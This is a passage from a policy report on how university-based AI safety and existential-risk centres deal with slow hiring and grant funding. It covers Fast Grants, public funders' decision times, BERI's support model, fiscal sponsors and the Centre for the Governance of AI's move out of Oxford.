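Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meeting was the success that took the least effort. It needed someone who understood both the research and the university's procedures, and who was willing to follow those procedures when they did no harm. Sandberg similarly recommends that centres find friendly "translators" elsewhere in the university. A department can help by giving centres a regular contact. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy has a vice-chair of its board for research centres, so a director at least knows whom to approach.

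FHI's administrators often joined its research discussions, and some helped write papers. Sandberg thinks this made them better at their jobs because they understood what the centre was trying to do. It also attracted people who could have earned far more elsewhere. Flynn, for example, had a Yale law degree and began as a volunteer doing basic office work. Other centres shouldn't count on finding such people, since FHI had to pay them on Oxford's ordinary scale.

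Researchers at FHI had no teaching duties and few organisational meetings, so they could spend most of their time on ideas. FHI looked for people with wide interests and was willing to take risks on them. It set up the Research Scholars Programme because many applicants for ordinary posts seemed too focused on one narrow topic. The programme gave younger people two years at FHI to try several topics.

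Short contracts let FHI take these risks. It usually hired people for two or three years and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered extensions to about 30% of them. He explains that dismissing someone at Oxford is almost impossible, so a centre that gives a long contract to the wrong person is stuck with them. He adds that short contracts attracted people who loved the work and put off those who mainly wanted a career.

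The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the forum discussion that short contracts also put off good mid-career academics, especially those with families, who would have to give up a permanent job. Another commenter thought the insecurity was bad for people's mental health. The 30% figure shows how selective FHI was, but not whether it kept the right people or how many good candidates never applied.

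Short contracts also create more work for the host department. Suppose a centre has 40 people on contracts that average two and a half years and end at different times. Each year 16 contracts run out. If the centre extends 30% of them, about 11 people leave, and it must hire 11 more to stay the same size. If people stayed ten years on average, it would need to hire only four a year. FHI's short contracts let it experiment with unusual people, but they also made it more dependent on the slowest part of the faculty and left it badly exposed to a hiring freeze. After two and a half years without hiring, the centre in this example would have 12 people left.

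A centre could use short contracts for junior researchers and offer five years or more to experienced ones, where its funding allows. Before it starts, it should agree with its department how many people it expects to replace each year and who will process the appointments.

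## Fast grants and other ways to fund research sooner

Public research funders usually take around six months to decide on an application, about as long as a slow university hire. Some private funders have decided in two days. A fast grant has a short application, and the funder promises a decision in days or weeks. This can bring a project forward by several months, but the centre must still hire staff, buy computing and get ethics approval in the usual way. There is only weak evidence that fast grants produce research as good as that funded by slower grants. There is better evidence that ordinary funders could decide sooner, because some have tested ways to do it.

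### How long public funders take

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, took an average of 6.49 months to decide on a proposal in the 2025 fiscal year. According to NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*, the average had stayed between 5.6 and 5.9 months over the previous four years. NSF's target for 2026 and 2027 is six months.

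At UKRI in Britain, the median time in 2025–26 was 195 days for projects that researchers proposed themselves and 127 days for calls on a set topic. Times Higher Education reports that UKRI wants to cut these times to 90 and 60 days by 2031. Wonkhe's *UKRI's new strategy* calls this quite an ambition, given the recent trend. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons grow about 3.4-fold in 195 days and 1.8-fold in 90.

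Rejected applicants can wait the longest to hear back. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research funder, an advisory council considers each application after peer review, and the director of the relevant institute then decides whether to fund it. Unsuccessful applicants generally get an automated message about 14 months after the council meets (NIH, 2026).

Rejection also makes the wait for money much longer than the decision time. A researcher who submits one proposal at a time, each with a 20% chance of success, needs five attempts on average to win a grant, which would take 32 months at NSF's 2025 speed. Doubling the success rate would shorten that wait as much as halving the decision time.

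### Delays since 2025

American funding has become less predictable as well as slower. NSF paused its grantmaking in June 2026. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks disruption to federal research grants, counts this as the third pause since President Trump returned to office that was unrelated to a shutdown, a budget crisis or a new fiscal year. Zhang (2026) reported in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* that by early September, NSF had issued over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years.

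The government shutdown stopped all new NIH grant spending from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to AAMC, the association of American medical colleges. NIH had also spent slowly at the start of the previous fiscal year, then caught up by paying for many years of research in lump sums, which left money for fewer projects. AAU, an association of research universities, cites an estimate that only 17% of applicants won a grant that year, the lowest rate in 30 years.

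NSF has loosened its review rules, which might speed up decisions. Since December 2025 a proposal has needed two outside reviews instead of three, and panel meetings have been optional, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. But quicker reviews don't help applicants while the agency isn't making awards.

Research funding has been interrupted in Britain too. When UKRI reorganised its funding in 2026, its biology council stopped taking applications for projects that researchers propose themselves. The University of Cambridge told its staff to expect the scheme to reopen within a few weeks.

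### What it costs to apply

*To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists, found that an average federal grant proposal took the lead investigator 116 hours and the other investigators a combined 55 hours. The hours spent were unrelated to whether the proposal won. At a 20% success rate, researchers spend 855 hours writing proposals for each grant awarded. These figures are approximate because the respondents volunteered for the survey and estimated their hours from memory.

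*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, across four schemes at two British research councils, writing and assessing an application cost an average of £24,445, or 3% of the sum requested. Since only 23% of applications succeeded, this came to 13% of the money awarded. Applicants bore 89% of the cost. The paper concludes that efforts to save money should focus on universities rather than funders, but this doesn't follow. Applicants do most of the work because funders require long applications, which universities can't shorten.

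In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2024) analysed a survey in which 2,640 American professors predicted how they would use their time over the next five years. They expected to spend about seven hours a week raising money. Among professors who expected similar funding, those who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan to spend significantly less on research. This contradicts what critics of the grant system often assume, that every hour spent on proposals is an hour lost to research.

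One explanation is that writing a proposal is partly research, because it forces people to read, plan and test their ideas. Another is that researchers with a promising idea work harder at everything. Myers used statistical controls to reduce the influence of this second factor but could not rule it out. Only 3.3% of the invited professors completed the survey, and they reported expectations rather than records of their time. The finding still weakens the argument that shorter forms would free time for research. It does not concern the wait for a decision, which is the greater problem for a centre studying current AI models.

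### How Fast Grants worked

The best-known attempt to remove that wait is Fast Grants, which began funding Covid-19 research in April 2020. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set it up in ten days with money from private donors. The application form took under 30 minutes to complete. The founders promised a decision within 48 hours, with the money to follow within a week.

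Fast Grants received 4,000 applications in its first week. Nature's *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) describes how 20 early-career scientists reviewed more than 6,000 proposals in all. At least three reviewers read each proposal, and a project could be funded even if only one or two of them thought very highly of it. Most funders average their reviewers' scores, which favours proposals that nobody dislikes. By the end of 2020, Fast Grants had made 260 awards, and its donors had given more than $50m.

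The rules in Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* favoured people who could start immediately. Applicants had to lead a research group at an academic institution and already be working on a project that could help within six months. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Recipients could spend the money on any Covid research they liked, but had to send a short monthly update and post their papers online when they submitted them to a journal.

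Fast Grants funded only about 4% of applications, a much lower rate than NIH or NSF, but it wasted little of the applicants' time. The 6,000 applications took half an hour each, or 3,000 hours in total. That is under 12 hours per award, compared with 855 hours for a federal grant. This comparison somewhat overstates Fast Grants' advantage, because its applicants had already planned their projects. The 20 reviewers had a much harder job, since each would have read about 900 proposals if every proposal had three readers.

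Fast Grants slowed down over time. It made more than 130 awards under its 48-hour promise, then allowed itself 14 days when it reopened in July 2020. The founders said that many of the obvious projects were already under way and that later proposals deserved closer study. They eventually paused applications because they had more good proposals than money.

Fast Grants still involved universities. Applicants could choose to receive the money themselves or through their university, and Fast Grants promised payment "as quickly as your university can receive it". It paid universities at most 10% for overheads, and a research office might reasonably be slow to help with grants that don't cover the cost of its work.

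### What the survey of recipients can't show

The founders later asked recipients what difference the money had made. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* reports that 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Nature puts the second figure at 67% and says 80 recipients took part. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a donor's description of the scheme, had earlier predicted that it would speed up research by as much as six to nine months.

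These answers are encouraging, but the survey included only winners. They had reason to be grateful to a funder that might support them again, and they had to guess what they would have done without the grant. The 180 or so recipients who didn't take part may have had less to report. A better comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed an award. If half of those applicants had completed their proposed work with other money, then probably only about half of the winners' projects depended on Fast Grants.

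Even if a project would not have happened without a fast grant, someone else might have made the same discovery. The best example from the founders of Fast Grants is SalivaDirect, a saliva test for Covid developed at Yale, whose School of Public Health couldn't fund it in time. But Fast Grants also paid for a study of saliva testing at the University of Toronto. If the Yale project had not found funding, a similar test might have arrived somewhat later.

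The survey also didn't measure the quality of the funded research. Shahar Avin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, told Nature that an important open question was whether the projects produced results as good as those of traditional grants. Cowen acknowledged that the existing system had achieved a lot, since NIH grants had paid for much of the research behind the mRNA vaccines. Although the survey is good evidence that researchers wanted money sooner, it is weak evidence of how much the public benefited from faster funding.

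### Quick funding for AI safety

Several funders have applied similar ideas to AI safety. In late 2023 the AI company OpenAI announced a $10m programme with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to support research on keeping AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $100,000 to $2m to academic groups, nonprofits and individuals. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the closing date, so someone who applied on the first day would have waited longer than four weeks. The programme had only one round.

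The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for several wealthy donors, makes Speculation Grants between its main funding rounds. An applicant needs to convince one or more people to whom the fund has given a budget, rather than wait for a panel. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical AI safety research had two stages. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and only those with promising ideas wrote a full proposal.

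The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, also used two stages. It received more than 800 applications from 42 countries in its first round, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects. Suppose a short application takes 20 hours and a full one takes 171, the figure from the survey of astronomers and psychologists. Two stages would have taken applicants about 33,000 hours, compared with 137,000 if all 800 had written full proposals. But a second stage adds another deadline and another round of reading, so this design does more to reduce work than to shorten the wait for a decision.

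The UK Alignment Project has more than £27m from governments, companies and charities, including £5.6m from OpenAI. Centres that test OpenAI's models may worry about accepting that money. OpenAI said it would have no influence over which projects win, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project as First 60 Grants Are Awarded*. The article also reported that a second round was due to open in summer 2026.

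The table compares promises and targets with actual decision times.

| Funder | Promise or target | Actual time | Taking applications in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, April 2020 | 48 hours | Under 48 hours at first | No |
| Fast Grants, from July 2020 | 14 days | Up to two weeks | No |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Four weeks after closing | Unknown | No |
| UKRI, researchers' own projects | 90 days by 2031 | Median of 195 days | Yes, with pauses |
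| NSF | Six months | Average of 6.49 months | Yes, with pauses |

Public funders are slower, but they publish their decision times. An AI safety funder could easily do the same by reporting the median and the slowest tenth, counted from the day each person applied. Applicants could then plan around a realistic date, and donors could see whether the funder was getting slower as it grew.

### Applicants who review each other

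Much of the delay at public funders comes from finding experts willing to review proposals. In distributed peer review, every applicant must also assess some of the rival proposals, so the funder has enough reviewers as soon as the call closes. The UK Metascience Unit's *A year in metascience (2025)* reports that a UKRI trial of this method cut about three months from the process, making it 53–65% faster than typical calls. If UKRI could cut its median decision time of 195 days by the same proportion, decisions would typically take 68 to 92 days, close to its 2031 target.

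The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tested whether applicants choose the same projects as experts. In the test, reported in *Applicants as reviewers*, 323 applicants scored 140 humanities proposals, and a conventional panel of eight judged the same set. The applicants chose ten projects and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Random selection would have put about 0.8 projects on both lists on average.

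According to RoRI, the research institute that ran the trial with the foundation, eight of the applicants' ten choices reached the panel's final stage. The two methods therefore agreed fairly well about which proposals were good but much less about which were best, and this disagreement doesn't show that the panel was right. The applicants' choices also depended partly on luck. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winners kept their grants.

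More reviewers make the scores more reliable. In the UKRI trial, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. Fast Grants used about three readers for each proposal, so its choices may have depended heavily on which readers each proposal was given. The same may be true of slower funders that use three reviewers, since taking six months to decide does not make the scores more reliable.

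Distributed review does not reduce the total work. In the German trial, each person spent about 60% less time reviewing, but at least three times as much time went into each proposal because there were many more reviewers. Applicants also have a motive to mark down strong rivals. This could be a particular problem in AI safety, where a specialised call might attract only 20 groups who all know each other's work. A centre studying dangerous capabilities may not want to describe its plans to competitors.

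### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest, or from those near the cut-off. The panel then doesn't have to argue over small differences between good proposals. The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a partial lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Its fellows check each application for quality, about 60% pass, and a draw decides which of these get money.

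The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the share of awards going to researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11% to 17%. Their share of applications also rose, from 13% to 19%, so much of the change may come from who applied. Applications grew from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, which gives the fellows more to read and, if the number of awards stays the same, lowers everyone's chances.

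A lottery isn't necessarily fast. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) set a closing date of 5 November 2025 and promised results by 15 April 2026, up to 161 days later. The draw takes minutes, but the Academy's fellows must first read the applications. The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded there isn't enough evidence to call partial lotteries highly effective.

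Lotteries also let a funder measure what its money achieved, an advantage that gets less attention. Chance alone separates the winners from the losers, so the funder can compare the two groups a few years later. Fast Grants had thousands of rejected applicants and could have done this. An AI safety funder with 40 good proposals and money for 20 could draw lots, then check after two years how many of the other 20 projects went ahead anyway.

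### Small awards by programme staff

The quickest option for a public funder is to let its own staff decide which proposals to fund. NSF skips outside peer review in two programmes, RAPID for very urgent research and EAGER for untested ideas that might be very important. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the programmes usually provide money in less than a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for typical federal science grants. NSF relied on them early in the pandemic, when researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were still waiting for NIH to approve any of their Covid proposals.

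An AI centre could make a case for a RAPID grant if a new model created a short-lived chance to study something, such as how students behave in the first weeks after its release. EAGER would suit an untried way of testing models, but neither grant can support a whole centre.

UKRI is moving cautiously in the same direction. Since October 2026, it has been introducing eight changes to how it assesses grants. It will expand distributed review and test whether its staff can reject weak applications before any expert reads them. It will also run AI on past applications to see whether the AI would have reached the same decisions. In the US, the Federation of American Scientists' *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health* proposes making NIH's pandemic-era fast funding permanent.

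Grant decisions made by staff depend on the judgement of a few people, so funders need to limit the size of these awards and check the decisions afterwards. Funders also need staff with time to read, because a programme officer who already handles hundreds of ordinary applications may take months to reach an urgent one.

### Favouritism, weak checks and short-term projects

A reviewer who has two days to judge an application written in 30 minutes will probably rely on the applicant's reputation. InfluenceWatch, a site that profiles donors and campaign groups, repeats complaints from The Washington Post that Fast Grants favoured people with prominent affiliations and that its hasty review would not produce well-designed studies. Fast Grants also let recipients choose whether to be named, which made favouritism harder for outsiders to detect.

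Slow review doesn't prevent this either. Of the researchers in von Hippel and von Hippel's survey who reapplied in 2012, 17 of the 35 with a recent federal grant won another, compared with one of the 15 without. Six months of peer review doesn't give newcomers an equal chance, although the sample is tiny and previous winners may simply be better researchers. The risk is greater in AI safety because grantmakers and applicants often come from the same small community. A funder can reduce it by publishing every award, barring people from judging their friends and colleagues, and reserving some money for applicants none of its staff have met.

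The complaint that fast grants have weak checks is partly right. NIH uses some of the months after peer review to look for financial conflicts of interest, grants that pay twice for the same work, and problems with human participants or biohazards. Fast Grants could skip much of this because most of its recipients worked at universities that would do it anyway. A fast funder that pays an individual directly can't assume that anyone will check a persuasion experiment or a test of biological knowledge before it starts. It should ask who will review the study's ethics and make payment depend on the answer.

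Donna Ginther, an economist at the University of Kansas, told Nature that public funders are also slower because they spend taxpayers' money and have much less tolerance for failure. Private donors can accept that a third of their small grants will achieve nothing, but a minister would have to defend each failure. This is a reason to keep quick awards small at first and give more to those that go well, as Fast Grants planned to do.

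Some critics also worry that fast funding steers researchers towards projects with quick results. Fast Grants did this deliberately by asking for projects that could help within six months. At an AI centre, this approach would favour testing the latest model over theoretical work that stays useful for years. But longer grants may not produce bolder research. Tham and Myers (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked American professors what they would do with an imaginary grant of a random size and length. Longer grants made tenured professors more likely to say they would choose riskier projects, but had no such effect on untenured professors. Professors were more likely to say they would start something new with a smaller grant, and would mostly use a larger one to expand existing work.

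The professors were answering a hypothetical question, and most staff at existential-risk centres have less job security than they do. Still, small, fast grants seem well suited to trying new ideas, and long grants to paying the salaries of people who already have good ideas.

### When the donor collapses

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave out very large sums quickly. It began making grants in February 2022, many of them for AI safety and other work on existential risk. Besides running an open call, it gave budgets to outside people who could recommend grants on their own judgement. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned. Some recipients never got money the fund had promised them, and the managers of the bankruptcy asked others to return what they had received. Effective Ventures, a charity that had housed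 many effective altruism projects, agreed in 2023 to repay nearly $27m.

Under US bankruptcy law, a failed company's managers can sometimes recover gifts it made in the two years before it failed, even from a charity that knew nothing of any fraud. If a centre has already spent £300,000 of a £400,000 grant on salaries when they demand the money back, it can return the remaining £100,000, but the other £300,000 must come from reserves, other donors or the university.

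More careful review of the applications would not have prevented this, because the problem was the donor. A university's checks on the donor might not have helped either, since professional investors with far better access to FTX also missed the fraud. Fast decisions helped grantees whose money arrived before the collapse, if they could keep it. But the fund's speed and size encouraged people to leave jobs and sign leases in reliance on a single donor's promise.

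A centre offered a large, quick grant should ask whether the foundation already has the money or depends on new gifts from its founder. If it depends on new gifts, the centre should avoid promising three-year contracts that rely on later instalments. Keeping a few months' salaries in reserve and having more than one donor also help, though a new centre can rarely do either.

### A two-week decision and a five-month hire

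Suppose a centre wants to study how people use a new AI model. A fast funder decides in two weeks, while UKRI takes its median of 195 days (28 weeks). The university then needs five months (about 22 weeks) to hire a researcher. In the table, the centre starts hiring only after the funder's decision, and nothing else delays the project. The last row uses METR's latest doubling time.

| | Ordinary grant, new researcher | Fast grant, new researcher | Fast grant, existing researcher |
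|---|---|---|---|
| Funding decision, weeks | 28 | 2 | 2 |
| Hiring, weeks | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| **Total weeks** | **50** | **24** | **2** |
| Growth in AI time horizons | 9-fold | 3-fold | 1.1-fold |

The fast grant more than halves the wait for a new researcher, but hiring accounts for over 90% of the remaining wait. If the funder decided in two days instead of two weeks, the project would start 12 days sooner. Using a job description that the university has already graded could save about as much time. When a centre can't hire at all, faster funding only adds to its unspent money, as happened at the Future of Humanity Institute.

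The terms of a fast grant can make the mismatch worse. If the funder wants results within six months, as Fast Grants did, hiring that takes five months leaves one month for the research. A funder that wants to pay for new staff should count the time from the researcher's first day, not from the award date.

The advantage of a fast grant also shrinks if the centre uses a long review to prepare. During the 28-week wait for UKRI, it could have the job graded, write the advertisement and get ethics approval. If this cut hiring time to 18 weeks, the ordinary route would take 46 weeks instead of 50. Most applications fail, so the centre would risk wasting this work, but much of it would be useful for its next application too.

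A fast grant works best when someone is already in post. A centre could arrange this by keeping half of one researcher's time free of commitments to any funder. If a full-time researcher costs £80,000 a year including overheads, this would cost £40,000 and let the centre start an urgent study 22 weeks sooner than if it had to hire. Between urgent studies, the researcher could work on testing methods that will outlast the current models. The difficulty is finding a donor who will pay for the time without knowing how it will be used.

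## Doing the work through an outside organisation

A centre that can't hire or buy quickly enough through its university can use an outside organisation. Its researchers can stay at the university while an outside charity employs their assistants and pays their suppliers. The charity can sometimes act within days and costs the centre little, but it can't replace ethics review or appoint an academic. The researchers can also leave and set up an independent organisation, known as a spin-out. A spin-out avoids most of the university's approvals, but it must pay for its own administration and loses some of the scrutiny that makes outsiders trust research. Some funders have gone further and designed research bodies that were never part of a university.

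### How a supporting charity works

The best-documented charity of this type is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It is independent of the University of California, Berkeley, and its staff work remotely.

A university group applies to BERI for support. Donors give BERI money, sometimes for that group specifically, and BERI hires the people and pays the suppliers the group needs. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the university doesn't have to grade the job and its purchasing thresholds don't apply. Most of BERI's employees and contractors work within the research groups and play no part in running the charity (elizabethcooper, 2024, *BERI is Hiring*).

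*Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, by BERI's then director, sawyer (2022), gives examples of BERI's work. BERI had hired a research assistant for a month on two days' notice. By comparison, the psychology department at Chapel Hill allows three to five weeks for a temporary appointment. BERI also hired software engineers and copy editors, paid for monthly software subscriptions and international contractors, and bought from suppliers that a university didn't support. Many of these purchases are small but awkward for a university finance office.

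More recently, in April 2026, BERI advertised for a part-time assistant for a robotics laboratory at Princeton. The job is remote, for ten hours a week at $35 to $50 an hour, with an initial term of six months. Wages for the term would total about $9,000 to $13,000, and few universities would find a full search worthwhile for a job that small.

Funders backed BERI because they thought universities were slow or inflexible. The Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* grant report explains an early award of $14,838 on the grounds that a body outside any university could help several organisations and act faster. In July 2017, a grant of $403,890 paid for BERI's work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* describes the foundation's "impression" that academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and administrative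 support.

Neither funder offered measurements. Open Philanthropy later gave $70,000 to enlarge BERI's 2024 group of collaborators, and justified the grant in almost the same words that *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023) had used to advertise the scheme. Open Philanthropy's reasoning is therefore not independent evidence that universities couldn't have provided the same services.

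### BERI's growth and what its users report

BERI reported working with 37 university groups and having two full-time core staff (BERI, 2024). By April 2026 it had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. Its 2026 home page lists over 150 groups and projects, 550 people and $33m of programme spending since 2017.

When BERI surveyed its users in January 2022, respondents thought that, on average, 35% of the projects it had helped would not have happened without it, and another 54% would have happened more slowly or with more effort. Only one respondent said that BERI had made any projects slower or harder.

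These results have much the same weaknesses as the Fast Grants survey. BERI ran the survey itself, only 28 of the 58 people it invited replied, and all the respondents were getting a free service they might want again. The averages also treat every respondent as having the same number of projects. The survey is good evidence that users liked BERI, but not of how many days they saved.

BERI's speed may also be hard to maintain as it grows. In 2026 it advertised for a deputy director whose work would fill five or six jobs at a larger organisation. About 35% of the deputy director's time will go on direct support for collaborations, according to BERI's *Deputy Director* advertisement. Like a university contracts office, a small team is quick only while it has spare time. BERI plans to hire more staff.

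### How much time a charity could save

Suppose a donor funds the British persuasion study through a supporting charity instead of the university, where it would take 28 weeks to start. The charity hires the Indian researcher to work from Bangalore, so the researcher needs neither a visa nor security clearance. A charity spending private donations doesn't normally have to hold a public tender, so it can order the £180,000 of computing within days.

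If choosing the researcher takes three weeks and they can start immediately, ethics review becomes the longest step, and the study can start after six weeks. But if the researcher must give three months' notice, the study starts after about 16 weeks. The assistant BERI hired on two days' notice was presumably already available.

This plan works only if the donor pays the charity directly. Once a university accepts a grant, the university's rules and the funder's conditions apply to the money, and paying the charity from that grant would itself be a purchase. The charity would also need a lawful way to employ someone in India.

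### Ownership, supervision and the university's remaining rules

In the US, an employer normally owns the copyright in what its employees write at work, while an independent contractor usually keeps the copyright in their own work unless a written agreement transfers it. If a contractor paid by BERI and a postdoctoral researcher write a program together, the program could therefore have more than one owner. They can avoid most disputes by agreeing in advance to release the code under an open licence, if the university's policy allows this.

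Supervision can also be awkward, because a professor tells the assistant what to do each day but the charity pays the assistant and has to deal with complaints or poor work. California law also makes it difficult to treat someone as a contractor if the hiring organisation controls how they work. If a professor sets a software engineer's hours and tasks for a year, the engineer may have to become an employee, with the taxes and benefits this involves.

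A professor who helps to run the charity has a conflict of interest if it also employs their assistants. *Outside Professional Activity*, a policy of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which the University of California manages, requires staff, including faculty and part-time staff, to report outside work and get approval for it. The laboratory must also review agreements with outside bodies before staff sign them. LBNL counts being a founder or director of an outside organisation as a financial interest, even if unpaid. Universities' rules differ, but an academic should expect to disclose such a role.

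BERI's own safeguards include a conflict-of-interest policy, audited accounts and a code of conduct for employees and contractors, all linked from its *Transparency* page. Staff can also complain anonymously to an outside mediator. But BERI publishes donors' names only with their permission, so outsiders can't always tell who paid for a project.

If a university researcher runs a study on people, the university's ethics board must still approve it, even when a charity pays the assistants. Data protection and export rules also still apply. A charity can't appoint a lecturer, admit a doctoral student or sign a contract on the university's behalf. It may also be unable to sponsor visas. BERI, for example, doesn't offer sponsorship even for its own deputy director.

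A centre that relies on a charity also takes on some of the charity's risks. One donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given BERI more than $7m by July 2022, according to the EA Forum. BERI later returned all the money it had received from FTX. Support may also end when a researcher changes jobs. One respondent to the 2022 survey lost BERI's help after leaving an eligible group and had to move their operations to another organisation.

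### Paying a fiscal sponsor

A project outside a university can use a fiscal sponsor, a charity that employs the project's staff and signs its contracts. BERI offers this service too. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* says that, for projects joining after June 2026, Educopia charges 15% of revenue if it takes legal responsibility for the project and its employees, and 10% if it only receives donations and passes them on. The Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Apereo Foundation* entry also lists a 10% fee for Apereo, which sponsors academic software projects.

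A project with $400,000 a year would pay Educopia $60,000 or $40,000. The higher fee is probably less than the salary of one experienced administrator, and it buys access to an existing finance and personnel system. Educopia accepts only projects with at least $150,000 a year in revenue, so it wouldn't suit a professor who needs someone to buy ten software subscriptions.

Fiscal sponsorship can also give a project time to set up its own charity. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, grew out of a Stanford group that BERI supported. According to Open Philanthropy, a $400,000 grant for the group's summer fellowships went through BERI in 2022. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page now lists its own charity documents and a British company. In 2025 MATS received $450,000 from BERI and about $20m from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a related foundation.

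### The Centre for the Governance of AI after Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI. It was part of the Future of Humanity Institute until it left Oxford in 2021, the year after the faculty froze the institute's hiring. The freeze gave a growing team an obvious reason to leave, but GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) doesn't explain the departure.

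Full independence took several more years. GovAI first became a project of Effective Ventures, the charity that later had to repay FTX money. GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation. It kept its office in the city of Oxford until it moved to London in April of that year.

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30 at the start of the year, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. A university team under a hiring freeze could not have done this. But funding for AI policy was growing quickly, and a team at a more accommodating university might also have expanded. GovAI doesn't publish how long its hiring takes, so we can't tell from its growth how much faster it became by leaving its university.

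Much of the growth was in administration. GovAI welcomed 11 new research scholars, who hold one-year posts, and listed 11 recent additions to its operations staff, including two hiring specialists, an office manager and a lawyer. A university provides these services to its centres, though the centres may find them slow.

GovAI spent $11.9m in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. About 60% went on staff costs, including visas and payments to visiting fellows, and 20% on premises and equipment, including some for fitting out the London office. The rest paid for lawyers, accountants, events and travel. GovAI is an ambitious organisation with a large training programme, so a spin-out with five researchers could cost far less, though it would still need accounts, insurance and someone to run the payroll.

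GovAI lists 28 publications, reports and working papers for 2025, on subjects such as bioterrorism, data centres and the labelling of AI agents. The list includes work with dozens of authors from other institutions, so it is a poor measure of productivity. GovAI has also been able to work to political deadlines. One of its directors served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, and its staff have taken temporary posts in the British government and at the OECD. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes its researchers' work in 2024 with the UK AI Security Institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use.

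It has kept some ties to universities. Its board includes Toby Ord, who works at Oxford, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now a research professor at Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings once improved the Future of Humanity Institute's relations with its faculty.

### What a spin-out has to arrange

A research grant is usually a contract between the funder and the university, so a director who moves a centre's work to a new organisation can't take unspent money along unless both agree. The new organisation also needs permission to use data and software that the university owns. Staff have to accept new contracts or transfer under employment law, and any continuing study on people needs an ethics board willing to oversee it. If the university is already on bad terms with the centre, it has little reason to do its part of this quickly.

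Leaving the university also changes which visa rules apply. A British spin-out may avoid the wait for security clearance, but it needs its own licence to sponsor workers. An American one may lose the university's exemption from the annual H-1B limit.

Some founders of AI safety organisations went outside universities for reasons other than slowness. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, launched LawZero in 2025 to develop safe AI away from commercial pressure. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, co-founded Transluce in 2024 to build open tools for examining AI systems. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave says academic computer science isn't structured to support training leading models, which takes more than 100,000 GPUs and a team of expensive engineers. Few nonprofits could afford to train such models either.

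### Research bodies outside university rules

A focused research organisation (FRO) is a nonprofit that spends about five years building one tool, dataset or method, usually on a budget of tens of millions of dollars. Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed the model for projects that are too big for one laboratory but not profitable enough for a company. An FRO can pay engineers competitive salaries and doesn't need them to publish papers.

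The FRO most relevant to AI is the Lean FRO, which since 2023 has developed Lean, a programming language in which computers can check mathematical proofs. AI companies use Lean to check proofs written by their models, so the project has been useful. But Lean was already ten years old when the FRO began, and some of this use would have happened anyway. An FRO suits a tool that many people will need for years better than it suits an AI policy centre, where a five-year plan could be out of date after a year.

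Parliament created Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) through a 2022 Act, and the government gave it an initial budget of £800m. Unlike most other public bodies, ARIA is exempt from public procurement law and freedom of information requests. Ministers can't abolish it in its first ten years, and its programme directors choose projects largely on their own judgement. One programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59m to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will behave safely.

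ARIA mostly pays other organisations to do research, and its exemptions don't extend to them. A university that wins an ARIA grant must still follow its own hiring and purchasing rules. ARIA's first research programmes began in 2024 and last for several years, so it is too early to judge whether its freedoms have produced better research. Its exemption from freedom of information law also has a drawback, because a journalist can't use that law to find out why ARIA rejected one project and funded another.

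In the US, NSF announced a similar experiment, Tech Labs, in December 2025. NSF planned to give each full-time team of researchers and engineers $10m to $50m a year, tie payments to milestones, and free the teams from many of the usual constraints of academic grants. Any Tech Lab has had less than a year to work, so it's too early to tell whether this arrangement is faster. The programme also depends on NSF's grantmaking, which has repeatedly stopped since 2025.

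### Slow peer review as a reason to leave

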